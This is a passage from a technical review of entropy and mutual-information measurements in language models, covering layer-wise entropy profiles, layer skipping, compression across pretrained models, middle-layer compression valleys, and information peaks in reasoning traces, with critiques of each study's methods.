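Ali and colleagues also asked two models to write a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log about each of 150 topics. They divided each text of up to 256 tokens into eight equal parts and computed a profile for each part. With Shannon entropy, the classifier identified the format with an AUC of 0.987 for Gemma-2-2B-it and 0.978 for Llama-3.2-1B-it. Rényi entropies with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5$ gave AUCs between 0.966 and 0.984.

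Every topic appears in all three formats, so the classifier cannot identify the format from the topic. But poems, articles and chat logs differ in how predictable their words are, and a chat log repeats the speakers' names and punctuation at regular intervals. The final output alone might be enough to identify the format. The experiment does not test the last layer's entropy alone, so it does not show what the earlier layers contribute.

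### Correct and incorrect answers

The paper's claims about accuracy became more modest. The first version, from February 2025, claimed that entropy profiles correlate with the accuracy of a model's output. In August 2025, Ali and colleagues still listed a correlation with "output correctness" among their three main findings, and added the results on output format and Rényi entropy. In February 2026, they moved the finding to an appendix, which says only that profiles contain some signal about correctness. The new abstract instead emphasises expansion, pruning and the effect of skipping layers, none of which appeared in the August 2025 abstract.

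The data come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A Llama model and a Gemma model answered the questions under three prompts. The "base" prompt presents only the question, the "instruct" prompt asks for only the correct option, and the "humble" prompt also tells the model to answer at random if it is unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Model's accuracy | AUC for recognising correct answers |
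|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Base | 51% | 0.74 |
| Llama | Humble | 59% | 0.70 |
| Llama | Instruct | 61% | 0.67 |
| Gemma | Base | 56% | 0.72 |
| Gemma | Humble | 55% | 0.73 |
| Gemma | Instruct | 56% | 0.68 |

These values are well above chance but too low for judging single answers. They also lack a useful baseline, because Ali and colleagues compared the classifier only with random guesses in the right proportions. Models are right more often when they are confident, so the probability a model gives to its chosen option might predict correctness just as well. The result would be more interesting if the full profile predicted correctness better than that probability alone.

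### Entropy is not memorisation

Another appendix suggests that a profile shows how memorised training data is distributed over the layers. Let $X$ be the data and $\hat\Theta_\ell$ the model cut off after layer $\ell$. Ali and colleagues treat the entropy of the layer predictions as an estimate of

$$H(X\mid\hat\Theta_\ell) = H(X) - I(X;\hat\Theta_\ell),$$

so a layer with lower entropy would hold more information about the data.

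But a model's information about the data depends on its cross-entropy loss, not on the entropy of its predictions. A truncated model that always predicts "the" with certainty has an entropy of 0 but has memorised almost nothing. The proposed interpretation would also imply that Llama models, whose entropy starts low, have memorised more after their first few layers than halfway through. Ali and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and it should not guide the interpretation of their other results.

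### Removing the layers that change entropy most

Classifiers can show only that profiles differ, so Ali and colleagues tested whether expansion and pruning matter for performance by removing layers while six models answered MMLU questions. Four of the models were the base and instruction-tuned ("it") versions of Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. The other two were the base Llama-3.2-3B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

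For each question, they ranked the layers by $\Delta H$ and skipped those with the greatest expansion, those with the greatest pruning, or the same number chosen at random. Skipping a layer means setting its update to zero, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. They varied the share of skipped layers from 10 to 50 per cent and took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability.

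Skipping only the layer with the greatest expansion reduced accuracy to chance (25 per cent) in both Llama models. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping expansion layers also did more harm than skipping pruning layers, but Gemma-2-2B-it showed the reverse. Ali and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning caused this. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.2-1B-it are also fine-tuned and show the usual pattern.

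### Was it the expansion or the position?

The shape of the Llama profile suggests another explanation for the collapse. The entropy starts low and climbs to a plateau, so the layer with the greatest expansion is probably one of the first. Transformers depend heavily on their early layers whatever happens to the entropy, so removing one could cause the collapse for that reason alone. Ali and colleagues do not report which layers they removed.

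Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other barely increased perplexity. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy on a test of common sense by up to 30 percentage points, but removing middle or late layers made almost no difference. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that Llama2-7B gets worse only gradually as more of its middle layers are removed, as long as the first and last layers are kept.

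Disrupted attention could also explain the collapse. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies the very large values that many models develop in the vector of the first token. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer's perceptron produces these values. Later attention heads then direct most of their attention to this token, which lets a head contribute almost nothing when its output isn't needed. Removing that perceptron's update to the first token eliminated this pattern of attention at every depth. Skipping the whole layer removes the same update. If the smaller Llama 3.2 models work in the same way, skipping their first layer would disrupt attention throughout the network, and the loss of candidate tokens might have little to do with the collapse.

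The first layer can rank highest for expansion only if the profile starts with the embedding, as it does in Ali and colleagues' sample program. If the profile starts after the first layer, the earliest layer they could have chosen is the second.

Random skipping does not control for a layer's position. A 16-layer model might answer half of the questions correctly, drop to 25 per cent without its first layer, and be unaffected by the loss of any other single layer. Skipping one layer at random would then give an average accuracy of 48 per cent, while a rule that always selects the first layer would give 25 per cent, even if the rule has nothing to do with why that layer matters.

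A better control would skip the same layer on every question, then compare the questions where that layer has the greatest expansion with those where it does not. Ali and colleagues chose layers separately for each question, so they may already have the data. If the same layer had the greatest expansion on every question, the experiment could not separate the effect of expansion from that of position, and they would need to compare that layer with its neighbours.

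### What the accuracy score can miss

Removing a later layer can also ruin a multiple-choice score. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B cut to its first 18 layers. This model scored 66 per cent on MMLU, but removing either of two attention heads, one in each of the last two layers, reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing either layer had little effect on other tests of knowledge. The model apparently kept the knowledge but could no longer choose the right letter. A collapse on MMLU in the experiment by Ali and colleagues could have a similar cause, which a test without lettered options would reveal.

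The method of removing a layer also matters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares setting a component's output to zero with replacing it by its average. Setting it to zero is more disruptive because it can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. If a layer mainly adds a fixed correction that later layers rely on, replacing its update with the average would preserve that correction. The Llama models might then still work without their layer of greatest expansion.

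*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can affect which layers appear important. In Llama-3.1-70B, a method based on removing layers selected the first layer and a scattered group of others. A method based on how much fine-tuning changes each layer selected only the last 16 of the 80 layers.

Finally, the scoring may understate the importance of pruning. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next layer changes them to 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.41 bits, but the answer is A either way, so skipping the layer does not affect accuracy. This kind of change may be common near the end of a model. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that the last stage of processing mainly sharpens the next-token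 prediction by removing features that add noise. That sharpening matters when a model writes text by sampling from its predictions, since an unsharpened model would choose A only 40 per cent of the time. Measuring the log probability of the correct option, as well as accuracy, would show what the models lose without their pruning layers.

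## Compression compared across many pretrained models

Entropy profiles describe the predictions that a lens decodes from each layer. Other researchers have measured how far the vectors themselves compress in released models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, with up to 75 models, in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that pretraining is a form of lossy compression.

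Lossy compression saves space by permanently discarding detail. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photograph that takes up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 as a JPEG. JPEG drops slight colour differences that people rarely notice. On this account, a language model keeps what helps to predict text and drops the rest.

The essay discusses how much of the training data, which is trillions of words, a model keeps in its much smaller set of weights. The experiments instead measure how much each vector keeps about the text that the model is currently reading. A model could store very little of its training data and still have a full copy of every prompt in its vectors, so evidence about one kind of compression is not evidence about the other.

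### Soft entropy in large models

Binning every dimension separately takes too much memory in a large model. Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, the estimator from Conklin's thesis, which compares the direction of each vector with a set of random directions. With $n = 100$ directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the probability that a token's vector $z$ receives for direction $i$ is

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\epsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\epsilon)},$$

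where the constant $\epsilon$ is called the temperature. They average these probabilities over all tokens, divide the entropy of the average by $\log n$ so that it lies between 0 and 1, and then take the mean over the model's layers.

The temperature makes models of different widths comparable. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines are all close to 0, and a fixed temperature would make wide models look more evenly spread. Conklin and colleagues therefore set the temperature to $\epsilon \approx 1/\sqrt{2d\ln n}$ for vectors with $d$ dimensions, which is about 0.005 when $d$ is 4,096. The cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so dividing it by $\epsilon$ gives a typical size of about 3 at any width.

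To find the mutual information with a set of labels, they also compute the entropy separately for the tokens with each label $x$:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,H(Z\mid X=x).$$

This formula weights each label by its frequency, which the regularity measure in the small-transformer experiments did not do.

Suppose there are two directions and two equally common words. Every "film" has the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and every "director" has (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and each word alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits, but the true mutual information is 1 bit because the vector always identifies the word. The softmax has the same effect as adding noise to the vectors, so the estimate can change during training, unlike the true mutual information in a deterministic network. However, the estimate then depends on noise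 that the model does not contain. Saxe and colleagues made the same objection to earlier measurements.

With 100 directions, the estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Among released models, the highest value for information about the current token was 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a vector almost surely identifies its whole prompt, so this estimator misses nearly all of that information. Soft entropy measures how well broad groups of vectors separate.

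### Inputs, targets and the bound

Conklin and colleagues plot each model on two axes. *Complexity* is $I(X;Z)$, the information the vectors have about the input, and *expressivity* is $I(Y;Z)$, their information about the target. The input at a given position is all the text so far. They take the target to be all the text that follows, not only the next token, because later tokens attend to this position and training adjusts its vector to help predict them too.

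Most long passages occur only once, so the researchers approximate the input and the target with short sequences of equal length, up to four tokens. In "The cat sat on the mat", the token-level labels at "sat" are "sat" for the input and "on" for the target, and the bigram labels are "cat sat" and "on the".

Their score for how well a model compresses is

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}.$$

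A score of 1 means that the vectors contain as much information about the following text as about the input. Conklin and colleagues treat the line where these amounts are equal as the information bottleneck bound. They tried to compute the actual bound numerically, but the algorithm failed for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens.

The straight line is a poor substitute for the real bound, which can be much lower, as they admit in a footnote. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ matches it 90% of the time. A representation that keeps $X$ intact has 1 bit about $X$ and 0.53 bits about $Y$, so it scores 0.53, the best possible score for a representation that keeps the whole bit. A noisier representation can score slightly higher, but none can exceed 0.64. A higher score can therefore mean that a model is at a different point along the real bound rather than closer to it.

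The line is not a strict upper limit at the token level, where the ratio could in principle exceed 1. The vector at "sat" also depends on "The cat", so it can help predict the next word in ways that "sat" alone cannot.

Rare sequences create a further bias. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each label would apply to only one vector, whether it came from the preceding or the following text. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal, and even an untrained model would score exactly 1. Conklin and colleagues found that models come closer to the line as the labels get longer, which they attribute to a pressure in training to represent words in context. Rare sequences probably explain some of this trend. The researchers regard their four-token estimates as unreliable, but found that estimates for one to three tokens had begun to settle by 5,000 text samples, half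 the number they used.

### Expansion, then compression

Conklin and colleagues followed training using OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They measured versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rises in a first phase. In the second phase, as the loss begins to level off, complexity falls while token-level expressivity holds steady. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same sequence for very small networks. With labels of three or four tokens, complexity and expressivity both fall in the second phase. The two phases also appear with 50 random directions instead of 100, and with text from two other datasets. "Compression" here means a fall in the vectors' information about recent tokens, which can occur without a fall in their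 overall entropy.

The 32-billion-parameter model follows the same path, but the smallest model oscillates after the first phase and slowly moves away from the line. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, but their results for two other families suggest that the amount of training data also matters.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
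|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Moves away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Does not approach the line |

Pythia 1.4B compresses although it has far fewer than 7 billion parameters. The table fits the explanation Conklin and colleagues suggest, that a model compresses only if it was trained on enough data but not more than it has room for. This remains a guess, because there is only one training run per model and each family uses different data and methods.

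### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 released models from six families. They correlated each model's measurements on web text with its average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Models with lower complexity tended to score better (a Spearman correlation of −0.38), while expressivity alone had no clear relation to scores (0.08). The optimality ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with scores. In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens just before it. Conklin found the same pattern in larger Pythia models.

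The strongest correlation, 0.76, was for *preference information*, the mutual information between the vectors and a label for whether raters preferred or rejected an answer. Preference information was measured on 10,000 samples from a dataset in which each prompt has one preferred answer and one rejected answer.

If the 47 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.52 would be about 0.27 to 0.70. But models in one family share training data, methods and often a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If each family counted as a single observation, there would be only six, and neither 0.52 nor 0.76 would be statistically significant. The strength of the evidence lies between these two extremes.

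Model size could also explain the correlation, since larger models usually score higher. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that hold the number of parameters constant, but these do not control for training data. Pythia 6.9B was trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo2 1B. More and better text could both raise a model's scores and lead it to compress further. If training data had a correlation of 0.7 with both scores and compression, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between them, nearly the observed value.

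Two models' complexity could also differ because of their tokenizers, even if they represented the text equally well. The token-level labels come from each model's own vocabulary, so models that split the same text differently have different inputs and targets.

Preference information has its own confounder, because many released models receive further training on human preferences. This training, which is also meant to improve instruction following, raised preference information in the Llama family and the latest Gemma release. On IFEval, a benchmark for instruction following, preference information correlated with scores at 0.39, while optimality had almost no correlation (0.07). Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers are also often more correct or relevant. A model that can recognise a correct answer would then have more preference information simply because it is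 more capable.

*Learning is Forgetting* says that these measures "predict" performance, but the correlations only describe the 47 models they were computed from. Testing prediction would require fitting the relationship on all but one model family, then estimating the scores of the family left out. The measures should also predict scores better than the model's loss on the same text, which requires no extra computation. The conference abstract mentions only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, while the full paper claims a wide array.

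Correlations across released models cannot show that compressing a model's vectors would improve it. Testing this would require training several models of the same size on the same data, with different amounts of pressure to compress. Soft entropy is suited to this because it is differentiable and can be part of a training objective. Conklin and colleagues suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave the tests to future work.

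### Matrix-based entropy

A second group of studies looks at how compression varies from layer to layer, and uses a different estimator. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put the vectors of a prompt's tokens into the rows of a matrix $Z$. The matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ show how the total squared length of the vectors divides among a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, the **matrix-based entropy** is

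$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

It is low when a few directions account for most of the squared length. For two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $c$, the eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$. The table shows four cases with two vectors.

| Two vectors | Shares $p_1$, $p_2$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length, perpendicular | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Equal length, cosine 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
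| Equal length, opposite directions | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular, one ten times as long | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

In the third case the entropy is 0, although the vectors are as far apart as two vectors of that length can be and a simple classifier could always tell them apart. In the fourth case the entropy is close to 0 only because one vector is long. Low matrix-based entropy therefore does not mean that the vectors are similar or that information is missing.

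### The valley in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues computed this entropy for every layer of several models. In Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern called a compression valley. The valley deepens during training, and among models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, it is deeper in the larger ones. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar drop and recovery in the newer models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

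Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer, and the average improvement was between 2 and 16 per cent. They suggest that middle layers discard noise while keeping the information needed for the tasks.

Their own comparison makes it doubtful that the valley produces this advantage. Intermediate layers also did best in BERT, where entropy stays high at every depth, and in Mamba, a model without attention, where it changes little. Within Pythia 410M, they found a strong relationship between a layer's entropy and its performance, but their measure of association has no sign, so it can't show whether lower entropy goes with better or worse results.

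Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to training a model to predict the next item in a sequence, because they found one in an image model trained this way but not in four image models trained differently. Mamba does not fit this pattern even though it also predicts the next token, so next-token training cannot be the whole explanation.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more specific cause in the very large values that many transformers develop in the first token's vector. Let $M$ be the squared length of that vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. They prove that

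$$\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. Along the direction of the first vector, that total is $M + \alpha R$, so the largest eigenvalue is at least $M + \alpha R$. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, one direction accounts for almost all of the total squared length, and the entropy must be close to 0.

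Suppose a prompt's 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times as long, the entropy falls to 0.002 bits, although the other 99 vectors have not changed.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that their upper bound on entropy was almost equal to the measured value in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, so the first token accounts for nearly all of the drop in entropy there. Across six models, changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. They got stronger evidence from Llama 3 8B by removing the perceptron update that makes this vector long. Entropy in the middle layers then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

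The first token is usually a fixed marker that opens every text, and it cannot attend to later tokens, so its vector is the same for every prompt. A valley caused by that vector is therefore not evidence that the model has discarded information about the text. This explanation also fits Mamba, which has no attention heads that could use such a token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless propose that the long vector organises processing into three stages. The first fifth of the layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers compress it and mix much less, and roughly the last 15 per cent refine the prediction of the next token. They found that simple classifiers worked best on vectors taken between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, while next-token prediction improved up to the last layer. Part of that improvement is inevitable because the logit lens, which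 they used to measure it, fits the last layer best.

Compression was also not linked to useful vectors in Evo, a model of DNA. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same long first vector and drop in entropy at layer 11, and it recommends taking vectors from layer 10, just before the compression begins.

### Three estimators, three meanings

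*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a third estimator. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input and rebuild it from the code. The code consists of binary digits, and the paper uses their entropy to estimate the entropy of the vectors. It applies this method to Llama 3.2-1B with 262,144 sentences, training a separate autoencoder for each layer and each of several token positions.

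Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It was higher in deeper layers, with no sign of a valley. The paper concludes that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The plateau could also come from the autoencoder, because a code with a fixed number of digits has a maximum entropy. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes it unlikely that the model loses the earlier text, though that text may become harder to extract.

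The three estimators differ in which vectors they compare and in what they count as compression.

| Estimator | Vectors compared | Meaning of compression | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft entropy | All tokens in 10,000 text samples | Less information about recent tokens | None |
| Matrix-based entropy | Tokens within one prompt | A few directions dominate | Large |
| Binary autoencoder | Tokens at one position in many sentences | Lower entropy of the binary code | Depends on the trained code |

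These differences can explain why the autoencoder found no valley. At any position after the first, it compares only ordinary tokens, which excludes the long first vector.

Findings about compression in the Pythia models depend on how it is measured. Skean and colleagues found that compression in the middle layers increases with model size up to 1 billion parameters, but Conklin, using soft entropy, found no steady trend with size. For Pythia 6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley forms about 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000 and then persists. Conklin and colleagues found that the same model's representations were still expanding late in training. These last two findings can both be right, because a single long vector is enough to create the valley, while soft entropy does not depend on vector length and is averaged over up to 5 million tokens.

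## Which tokens of a reasoning trace carry information about the answer

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure single tokens in the output of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before answering. These studies use two quantities that are easy to confuse: uncertainty about the next token and information about the final answer.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "So" or "Wait" next, which is 1 bit of entropy. If it then answers correctly 60 per cent of the time after either word, the choice gives no information about whether the answer will be right. If it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time after "So" and 30 per cent after "Wait", the choice gives 0.30 bits. The choice cannot give more than 1 bit, because a token or a whole step adds at most its own entropy. Usable information has no such limit, so even a fully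 predictable token can help a computationally limited reader.

### Tokens where the reasoning branches

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty about the next token at each position as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This needs no estimator because the model outputs those probabilities.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B generated over a million tokens answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20 per cent had an entropy above 0.672. If these values are in nats, four in five tokens were more predictable than a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of about 0.693.

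The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*, because the reasoning can go in different directions after them.

They tested this by changing the temperature separately for forking tokens and for the rest. A higher temperature makes sampling more random. Lowering it at the forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forking tokens than elsewhere, where it could turn the output into nonsense. This is unsurprising, since there is usually only one acceptable way to finish a word.

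In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. In their main experiment, Wang, Yu and colleagues compared the usual method, which updates the model on every token, with a version that uses only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

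| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 tokens | 7,227 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 tokens | 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 tokens | 5,508 tokens |

The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME questions, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6 to 56.7 per cent. Training the smallest model on only the other 80 per cent of tokens made it much worse.

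When a model writes a token to which it gave probability $p$, the training gradient for that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but 0.001 for one with probability 0.999. The model can therefore learn little from tokens with probability near 1, however much information they carry about the answer.

This does not explain why leaving them out improved the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that doing so keeps the model exploring, since average entropy stayed higher during training. The traces also became longer, by 24 per cent in the largest model and 61 per cent in the middle one, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. Outside the Qwen family they tried only Llama-3.1-8B, which scored so low on AIME under both methods that they consider the result less convincing.

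Forking tokens clearly matter for training, but the experiments did not measure how much the choice at a fork reveals about the answer. One could measure this by sampling many continuations after each option and comparing the answers, as in the example with "So" and "Wait".

### Peaks of information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, set out to measure the second quantity. They took the last-layer vector from which a model produces each token of its trace, and obtained a vector for the correct answer by feeding that answer to the same model. They then estimated the dependence between the two with the **Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC), which measures whether cases with similar token vectors also have similar answers.

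The first step is to turn the distance between any two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$k(u,v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For $n$ cases, let $K_X$ be the table of similarities between the trace vectors and $K_Y$ the table for the answers. With a matrix $C$ that subtracts the averages,

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X\,C\,K_Y\,C).$$

Suppose two problems have the answer 5 and two have the answer 9, and similarities are 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If the trace vectors form the same two groups, HSIC is 0.44. If each group of trace vectors contains one problem with each answer, HSIC is 0. The mutual information is 1 bit in the first case and 0 bits in the second, so HSIC detects the dependence but does not measure it in bits.

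It also depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$, which Qian and colleagues chose by searching between 50 and 400. Two vectors 100 apart have a similarity of 0.14 when $\sigma$ is 50 and 0.97 when $\sigma$ is 400.

The experiment used six reasoning models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 problems from the MATH dataset. In each trace, HSIC was mostly low and stable but jumped at a few tokens. A peak was defined as a value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile, a standard rule for outliers. Peaks made up between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent of tokens. Normally distributed values would exceed this threshold 0.35 per cent of the time, so the peaks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the fewest, were not much more common than chance would produce.

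More basically, it is unclear what the peaks measure. Mutual information describes how two quantities vary together across many cases, but Qian and colleagues draw a separate curve for each problem. A single problem has one correct answer, which has zero entropy, so its mutual information with anything else is zero. The paper does not explain which samples the estimator compares within a problem. If it treats the coordinates of the two vectors as samples, a peak means only that the vectors have related patterns of values, which is not information about which answer is correct.

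The scale is also unexplained. With similarities between 0 and 1, the formula cannot give a value above 1, yet the published averages reach 4.04. They must have been rescaled or computed with a different formula.

Qian and colleagues applied the model's output step to the vector at each peak to see what the model was about to write. The most common words included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let", which they call thinking tokens, but in QwQ-32B "To", "the" and "we" were prominent. The researchers didn't compare the word counts at the peaks with how common the words are elsewhere. The traces also averaged no more than 512 tokens, which suggests a cut-off at that length, so words that open a solution, such as "Okay" and "First", were more likely to appear.

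Non-reasoning versions of the models had lower values on average and less pronounced peaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical peak was 3.4 interquartile ranges from the median before reasoning training and 4.5 after. In Qwen2.5-32B, this distance barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.60.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, repeated the measurement on other kinds of problem. The distilled Llama-8B model had at least one peak in 87 to 97 per cent of problems in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. The distilled Qwen-7B model had one in 63 per cent of mathematics problems and 80 per cent of code problems, but in only 1.5 per cent of commonsense problems and no logic problems. These peaks are therefore not a general feature of reasoning, though the comparison is imperfect because they limited Qwen-7B to 512 tokens and Llama-8B to 4,096,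 and used a different bandwidth for each.

They also used the logit lens to find tokens whose layer-by-layer prediction settles only in about the last 15 per cent of the layers. Between 63 and 94 per cent of peak tokens settled this late. But a large share of all tokens do too, so the overlap means little unless peak tokens settle late more often than other tokens do.

### Preventing a model from writing "Wait"

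Qian and colleagues tested whether thinking tokens matter by setting their probabilities to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell markedly, but suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. This control is weak if the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, because most of those would rarely occur in a mathematical solution. A fairer control would suppress tokens that are as common as the thinking tokens but do not appear at peaks.

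In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. They blocked every token containing words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "check".

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5% | 73.3 → 71.3% | 66.7 → 68.0% | 16–31% |
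| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0% | 70.0 → 69.3% | 59.3 → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7% | 81.3 → 83.3% | 66.7 → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The changes in accuracy on AIME are tiny. Each year's competition has 30 questions, so over five runs a difference of 2 percentage points is three answers out of 150. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also reports that penalising such words left accuracy on 500 MATH problems almost unchanged and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. But blocking lowered the score of a vision model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent on one test of visual reasoning.

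Different choices of which words to block may explain the disagreement. Qian and colleagues' thinking tokens include "So", "Let", "Then", "Since" and "Therefore", which introduce the next step of an argument. Wang, Feng and colleagues left all of these available and mainly blocked words that express doubt. Blocking the ordinary connectives could have caused the accuracy loss. If so, "Wait" and "Hmm" matter less than their appearance among the peaks suggests. The models also differ. Most of Qian and colleagues' models were trained on another model's traces, while Wang, Feng and colleagues used models trained by reinforcement learning.

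Blocking a word also does not prevent the reasoning it introduces. Qian and colleagues saw models write "But wait" when they could not begin with "Wait", and Wang, Feng and colleagues found that models still checked their work, though less often. These experiments show how much a model depends on particular words, but they provide little evidence about the information in the vectors that produce those words.

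### Fano's inequality

Qian and colleagues connect information to accuracy through **Fano's inequality**. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, one of $m$ possibilities, and let $Z$ be whatever someone uses to guess it. If the guess is wrong with probability $p_e$, then

$$H(Y\mid Z) \le H_b(p_e) + p_e\log(m-1),$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. To correct the guess, one would need to know whether it is wrong, which takes at most $H_b(p_e)$ on average, and if so which of the other $m-1$ answers is right. A guesser with much remaining uncertainty must therefore make errors. In the other direction, the best possible guess is wrong with a probability of at most $\tfrac12H(Y\mid Z)$, with entropy in bits.

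If there are four possible answers and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, the best guess is wrong between 19 and 50 per cent of the time. The error rate is 19 per cent if one answer has a probability of 0.81 and the other three are equally likely, and 50 per cent if two answers are equally likely and the others are impossible.

Qian and colleagues apply both bounds to a model's own answers, with its sequence of hidden vectors as $Z$. The upper bound does not hold there, because their proof replaces the model's error rate with that of an ideal guesser, and a model can answer wrongly even when its hidden vectors contain information about the answer.

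The bounds also do not explain the peaks. They contain the sum of the information about the answer that each vector adds to the earlier ones, so a peak that repeats known information adds nothing to the sum. For a mathematics problem, the later vectors add no Shannon information about the answer, because the first vector almost surely identifies the prompt, which determines the answer.

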